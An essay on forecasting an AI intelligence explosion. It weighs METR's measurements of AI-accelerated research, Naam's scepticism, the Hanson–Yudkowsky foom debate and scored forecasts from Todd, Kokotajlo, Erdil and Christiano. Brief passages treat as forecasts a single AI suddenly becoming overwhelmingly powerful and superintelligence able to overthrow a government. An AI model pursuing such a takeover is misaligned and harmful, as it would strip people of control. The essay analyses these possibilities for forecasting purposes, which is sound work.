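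In *Updates from METR report*, published on 12 November, Davidson (2026) says he thinks METR's findings strongly support an earlier date for the full automation of AI research, because AI is already better at this research than he had realised and is improving faster. He thinks they give weaker support for an intelligence explosion after that date. To assess whether one would follow, he divides the feedback loop into three stages and considers what METR's findings imply about each.

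The first stage is how much extra research labour more capable AI provides. A moderate rise in the capability index produced a large rise in labour, so Davidson considers this stage much stronger than he used to.

The second is how much that labour adds to total research effort when computing power is limited. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing power is evidence against some economists' argument that growth in labour would add almost nothing unless computing power accelerated too. Experiments could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always thought more plausible. Progress might also depend on methods that work only at ever larger scales. He considers this stage of the argument only slightly stronger than before.

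The third stage is how much capability a given increase in effort produces. Reinforcement learning gave developers unusually large gains for their effort, so Davidson slightly raises his estimate for this stage. Much of that gain may not recur, because developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small share of their computing power.

If progress really has doubled in speed, at least one of the stages must be stronger than sceptics believed. Someone who doubts that AI did much of the work has to conclude that it was the third stage, because the same human effort must then have produced more progress. Davidson nevertheless says an explosion "still could go either way". He adds that full automation would probably make progress two or three times faster even if progress never accelerated afterwards.

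### Naam's sceptical case

Six weeks before METR's assessment, the writer Ramez Naam published the most detailed recent argument against an explosion, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely fast compared with other technologies. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His reasons include sharply diminishing returns, the exponentially growing resources needed to keep up the pace, and the possibility that developers need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also sees no sign of a runaway acceleration, though he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

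If the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger, as Naam estimates, k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback would eventually make progress only 11% to 25% faster. METR's central estimate is well above this, and a k of 0.44 would mean the loop needs to be a little over twice as strong. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that AI's contribution was about 60% of what the loop needs also suggests a smaller shortfall than Naam's. Naam therefore probably underestimated the loop's strength, at least at Anthropic. His figure is still possible if the true value is near the bottom of METR's range, and it fits Google DeepMind's report of steady progress.

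His broader conclusion has held up better, because none of the later evidence shows that k has reached 1. Cotra's calculation also supports his point that developers may need better AI just to maintain their pace.

In November, Naam (2026) returned to the subject with data from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google with the length forecasters infer from benchmark scores. The inferred lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The figure in the original AI 2027 scenario was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

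An exponential trend would close even these large gaps quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon on real research tasks also doubled every 3.6 months, as in METR's trend, it would be only about 18 months behind. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, benchmark trends overstate both the horizon on real research tasks and how fast it grows. However, four months is a short period for measuring a growth rate, and researchers tend to give AI harder tasks as it improves.

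### Measurements for the next year

Time horizons measured over the next year could reveal a large change in the growth rate but probably not a small one. The table starts from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and uses a working month of 167 hours.

| Pace after November 2026 | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| Returns to doubling every seven months | About 90 hours, or half a working month |
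| Stays at 3.6 months | About 270 hours, or 1.6 working months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 3.6 months | About 390 hours, or 2.3 working months |
| Growth rate doubles again, to a doubling every 1.8 months | About 2,700 hours, or 16 working months |

A steady pace and a gradual acceleration differ by a factor of only 1.4, well within METR's usual margin of error. The other two outcomes should be visible, but only if METR tests old and new models on the same tasks, because a change of tasks could look like a change of pace, as it did in January.

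Repeating the Anthropic assessment would help more. If the rise was a one-off, the company's index would continue along its new, steeper line, or fall back towards the old slope as the effect of Mythos wore off. If the rise is continuing, each new generation of models would steepen the line again. dprkay expects a delay between a better model arriving and affecting research, so the assessment would need to cover several generations and include the dates of unreleased models.

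METR would also have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed. A strengthening loop would show up as a speed-up in labour that keeps raising the growth rate while computing power grows no faster than before. A growing speed-up in labour isn't enough by itself, because the steady pace requires that too. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed from the report would show most directly whether this is happening. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave METR the same access, METR could find out whether the companies really differ or just measure progress differently.

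Real research tasks are the best check on whether gains extend beyond benchmarks. OpenAI could choose a fixed set of two-to-four-hour tasks now and report each new model's success rate on them, so that a shift to harder assignments wouldn't hide improvement. METR could repeat its test by asking future models to design evaluations and having its staff judge them without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each one. None of the AI designs was useful in November, so even a few useful ones would suggest improvement.

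## Which background knowledge should a forecast use?

Forecasters who accept the same measurements of AI progress can expect very different futures because they trust different kinds of background knowledge. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which kind to trust in a long exchange of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.

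Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that long-term trends were suggestive but not strong evidence. Hanson's theory of economic eras also implied that growth might one day accelerate until output doubled every week to month. They disagreed most about whether a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

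### Theories with a track record

Hanson relied mainly on concepts from the study of economic growth. Researchers had already used them to understand many past innovations, so he trusted them more than a theory devised for one unprecedented event.

Hanson illustrated the problem with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools help to improve one another. The company plans to keep improving them in private until it can take over most industries. Real tools often improve one another too, but the gains usually run out quickly. He counted at most three cases in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

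The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AI systems should do any better.

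Yudkowsky answered that a takeoff depends on how quickly and strongly a project's output feeds back into its own abilities. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but didn't make their brains faster or larger. Engelbart's case is good evidence that a brilliant head start and some feedback aren't enough for a takeoff. It is weaker evidence about AIs that do research, because the feedback might be much stronger for them.

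### When the researchers change

Yudkowsky thought the right method depends on the problem. If engineers understand every part of a system, they can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first Moon rocket. If a project resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic, the outside view is better. But if the causes change, forecasters will disagree about which past cases are similar. For such problems, Yudkowsky recommended a "weak inside view", reasoning about the causes but drawing only rough conclusions. He was willing to say that progress should speed up, but not that the doubling time should halve.

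Fermi's reactor shows how much a good theory can add to a forecast. Fermi correctly calculated in advance that the pile could sustain a reaction once it had between 56 and 57 layers of uranium. A forecaster with only the graph of neutron counts would have expected the count to level off again, as it had after every earlier step. The example also supports Hanson's view, because physicists had already tested their theory of neutrons.

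In 2008 Yudkowsky wouldn't have bet against extending Moore's law to 2015, because the same kind of researchers would still be designing the chips. He objected only to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, when the researchers would be different.

Yudkowsky later connected this argument to the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. In 1976 Lucas argued that a statistical relationship observed under one economic policy may not survive a change of policy, because people adjust their behaviour. Inflation and unemployment are the standard example. Suppose that

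u = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expect, all in per cent. When prices rise faster than expected, wages lag behind and firms hire more workers. If people always expect 2% inflation, unemployment is 6% in a year with 2% inflation and 5% in a year with 4%. An economist who saw only these figures might advise the government to accept 4% inflation permanently in return for lower unemployment. But people would come to expect 4%, and unemployment would return to 6%. The United States had a similar disappointment in the 1970s, when both rates rose above 8%, although higher oil prices were also to blame.

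The economist's data were accurate but couldn't show the effect of expectations, because expectations had never changed. Similarly, the speed of the researchers' minds has stayed constant throughout Moore's law. If the researchers ran on the computers they designed, each doubling of computing speed would take half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model. Yudkowsky uses this scenario to show that anyone who forecasts unchanged progress is also making an assumption about the researchers. He doesn't treat it as a realistic estimate.

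Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic objecting that we can count transistors, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of improving a chip. He replies that if difficulty followed any regular curve steep enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers couldn't have kept progress exponential, yet they did. This reply assumes constant research effort, but effort in the chip industry rose 18-fold. A growing workforce could have kept progress exponential even if the returns to research were too weak for an explosion.

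The chip data still support his conclusion for chips, because they imply returns to research, r, of about 5. The same reasoning is much less conclusive for software, where estimates of r are close to 1.

The Lucas critique is a reason to think an old relationship may fail, but it can't be used to predict what will replace that relationship. For example, AI researchers might think much faster and then have to wait for experiments and factories, in which case the new pace of progress would depend on things that hardly limited human researchers.

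### Theories that fit any conclusion

Hanson replied that it is "way too easy, to generate new mechanisms, accounts, theories, and abstractions." An inventive person can find a theory that fits the past and supports almost any forecast. He therefore wanted forecasters to test a theory on familiar cases before applying it to unfamiliar ones. He did not think the lack of close precedents for AI was a reason to trust an untested theory.

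Yudkowsky pointed out that a well-tested idea can support several forecasts. Moore's law could describe how computing power rises with time, with investment or with the amount of human thought that goes into chips. All three descriptions fit the same history, but they imply different futures if AI takes over chip research.

Yudkowsky also criticised Hanson's model of an economy with machine intelligence, which used the standard idea from growth theory that productivity rises with practice. Like most simple economic models, it added all labour into one total, so having a hundred times as many workers was equivalent to having workers who thought a hundred times as fast. Yudkowsky objected that more workers can't always replace faster ones, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. A company with chips a hundred times as fast could run the same researchers at a hundred times the speed,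 or run more of them, and would choose whichever worked better. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed separately in research.

That concession weakens the appeal to tested theories, because economists had tested theirs on cases in which the speed of thought barely varied. Yudkowsky's theory had not passed such tests either. Hanson said that testing is a matter of degree and should affect how confident we are in a theory, without ruling out new ideas altogether. The disagreement was therefore about how much confidence an untested theory deserves.

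A forecaster who models AI progress on a past trend still needs a reason to think that the two have similar causes, because past trends have had very different shapes. In Yudkowsky's examples, the number of books written in Europe grew faster than exponentially after the invention of printing, the number of scientific papers doubles roughly every 27 years, and chess programs gain Elo points linearly as their computing power grows exponentially.

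### Why the past can't settle the dispute

A record that fits two hypotheses equally well leaves their odds unchanged, so a forecaster who starts at 1% and one who starts at 10% both keep those estimates. The gap could come entirely from how much they trust one theory, even if they agree about every measurement and every step of the mathematics. Suppose both think a sudden takeover is 50% likely if Yudkowsky's theory is right and impossible if it is wrong. The forecaster who gives the theory a 20% chance of being right then puts the probability of a takeover at 10%, and the one who gives it a 2% chance puts it at 1%.

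New evidence can bring the two forecasts closer together. An observation ten times as likely under the theory of a takeover as without it would raise the 1% to about 9% and the 10% to about 53%. An observation a hundred times as likely would raise them to about 50% and 92%. But the forecasters must also agree on how strongly an observation supports the theory. If one thinks rapid progress in mathematics is ten times as likely before a takeover and the other thinks it is equally likely either way, their forecasts may move further apart.

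Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of economic eras failed to continue. Hanson put the probability of this at between a quarter and a half, or "one or two bits of surprise" (one bit corresponds to a probability of 1/2, and each further halving adds another bit). He was therefore only moderately confident in his own extrapolation, though he thought it was better supported than Yudkowsky's theory.

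A forecaster can give weight to both kinds of knowledge, but should state each outcome and its probability rather than simply average them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, which gives about 270 hours in November 2027, and a 20% chance that the growth rate doubles again, which gives about 2,700 hours. The average is about 760 hours, which matches neither outcome.

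### When a mechanism earns its complexity

A forecast should include an extra mechanism if it makes testable predictions that a simpler account doesn't. A theory that AI progress will accelerate at some unspecified time is hard to test. Suppose the theory says the acceleration will start in one of the next 20 years, each equally likely. Under the theory, there would still be a 75% chance of seeing no acceleration in the first five years, and a forecaster who began with 10% confidence in it would still have nearly 8% after seeing none. If the theory predicted that the acceleration would start within five years, seeing none in that time would refute it.

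Forecasters should also measure the mechanism's parameters separately, not just estimate them by fitting the curve. A model of AI research is easier to test if they first measure the growth in labour, computing power and software efficiency, then check whether the model predicts the overall pace of progress.

A mechanism can also include details that the forecast doesn't depend on. Yudkowsky's example is a theory of growth in which people create new ideas by combining old ones, perhaps three at a time. With 100 old ideas there are 161,700 combinations, and with 200 there are more than 1.3 million. But these numbers matter to the theory only because they imply that there are more ideas than people to explore them. Growth data can support that conclusion without showing that people combine ideas in threes.

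By these standards, a current forecast should include AI's contribution to AI research. METR and the AI companies are trying to measure it, and even moderate feedback from AI to AI research changes the expected pace of progress. The claim that this feedback will continue for many orders of magnitude has much weaker support, because nobody has measured returns at levels of AI capability that don't exist yet.

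### From curves to consequences

Even with a perfect forecast of a benchmark score, we wouldn't know what an AI with that score could do. In 1988 Moravec estimated that a computer performing 10 trillion calculations a second might do the whole job of the human brain. The fastest supercomputers passed that speed soon after 2000, but nobody had software that could make them think like people. Hardware trends alone therefore don't predict when the software will exist. This doesn't contradict Moravec's forecast, which put human-level machines around 2028, after such computing power had become cheap.

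Models are also less productive than their test results suggest, because they still lack some basic ability to learn. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says it is naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all office work.

Medicine has other obstacles. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) explain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether computer simulations or reformed institutions could make drug testing faster.

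*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims. The first is that AI will automate most AI research within a few years and speed it up dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human. The third is that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. A forecaster can accept the direction of each claim and still doubt its speed.

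Each claim also depends on the ones before it. Someone who gives the first a 60% chance, the second a 60% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if both are true should give all three together only an 18% chance. A trend in time horizons is evidence mainly about the first claim. To judge the later ones, a forecaster needs to know how AI learns, how companies adopt technology and how quickly governments change their rules.

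### How forecasters have fared

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of forecasts with results. Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records of predicting world events. He also scored his own predictions, including some he made as a member of LEAP, a forecasting panel. He compared predicted values with outcomes and, for his own forecasts, also checked whether the results fell within his stated ranges.

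| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
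| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were low, though higher than most people's. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

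The largest forecasting error concerned mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected AI's ability to find new ideas to lag further behind its ability to answer hard test questions. A forecaster can therefore also go wrong by assuming that a benchmark overstates what AI can do.

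Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes about trends. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Treating each doubling as equal progress works at the bottom of an S-curve, where doubling the score roughly doubles the odds of success, but it can't work near the top.

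*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) looked extreme when it came out but did comparatively well. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. At that speed, developments the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. But the scenario's most dramatic steps depend on feedback that was still weak during the scored period, so its good record so far is limited evidence for them. Kokotajlo and colleagues also explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later.

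The results in the table are less independent than they look, because faster progress in reasoning and coding could explain most of them. Several misses may therefore reflect a single mistake about the trend after 2024. Todd also chose which of his predictions to include, and some were informal. Eighteen months of surprises show that forecasters should have expected more progress over that period, but not that the next surprise will be in the same direction.

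A different set of forecasts gives a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026, five of the 12 had been resolved, and only the prediction of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

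The two records are compatible. Todd's largest misses are about test scores and mathematics, whereas some of the Ledger's are about whole occupations. Todd also correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. Since 2025, people have tended to underestimate what AI can do in tests more than how quickly it changes the economy.

### What current forecasters rely on

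Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed their forecasts on Patel's podcast in November 2026. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will, before 2029, produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil gives about 20%.

They disagree mainly about a software-only explosion, in which AI keeps improving itself with a fixed stock of computing power and roughly fixed data from the outside world. The feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude to produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give that a high probability, and puts it at 10% to 20% over the next three years.

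Kokotajlo expects companies to fully automate AI research, and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, though he isn't certain. Current weaknesses, such as models needing large amounts of data to learn, would soon disappear as research sped up. His forecast relies on a theory of what happens after automation, as Yudkowsky's did in 2008, but he can also point to AI systems that already do part of this research.

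The gap between them is smaller than it sounds. Erdil's probability of 20% is odds of one to four, so evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not would raise it to 50%. They agreed that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

Their expectations for the longer term differ more. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. *Summary of Epoch’s AI timelines podcast* describes an earlier conversation in which his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year was between 2055 and 2060. These are different events, so the two dates don't show how far he has changed his mind.

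Kapoor and colleagues start from how societies adopt technology. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but think people and organisations will set the pace of social change. Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they counted even electricity and the internet as "normal".

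This position is compatible with a wide range of capability forecasts. AI could improve a thousandfold while hospitals, courts and schools took decades to change. But the evidence comes from earlier technologies, and people did the work of adopting those. If AI systems could run companies, design trials and write software for old institutions, that history might be a poor guide, for the same reason Yudkowsky gave about Moore's law. Regulation and physical experiments would still take time, so some delays should remain even then.

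Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, draws the opposite lesson from AI's progress on checkable tasks. Patel previously thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Both positions depend on how much of AI research resembles mathematics, where a computer can check each result.

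### Forecasts to check by the end of 2028

Kokotajlo's prediction about 2027 is the clearest early test. If companies fully automate AI research, the share of code changes that need a person should fall close to zero (it was about 88% at Google DeepMind in October 2026), and AI should be choosing which experiments to run instead of people. A company could reach the first milestone well before the second, so forecasters should agree in advance on what counts as full automation.

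Christiano has made an even bolder forecast. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if development doesn't slow down. If it hasn't arrived by November 2027, that will count only weakly against his view. His forecast gives that outcome a probability of about 67%, while a sceptic who gave superintelligence a 5% chance would give it 95%, so the result would favour the sceptic by a factor of about 1.4. The arrival of superintelligence would favour Christiano by a factor of nearly seven.

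What happens by the end of 2028 will also only partly settle the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil. An explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by a factor of at least 2.5, and the absence of one would favour Erdil's by a factor of at least 1.6.

Erdil has also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo should expect at least as much, so we couldn't choose between their forecasts if these predictions came true. If they failed, that would count against both forecasts, but more against Kokotajlo's, because he expects superintelligence in 2027.

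Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers keep rejecting the papers while scores on checkable tasks rise, the gap they describe is real and may delay the automation of AI research. If AI agents begin to produce work that reviewers accept, the next question is how quickly other fields change. New drugs, for example, might reach trials much sooner but spend as long in them as before, which would support their view that institutions determine how fast change happens.
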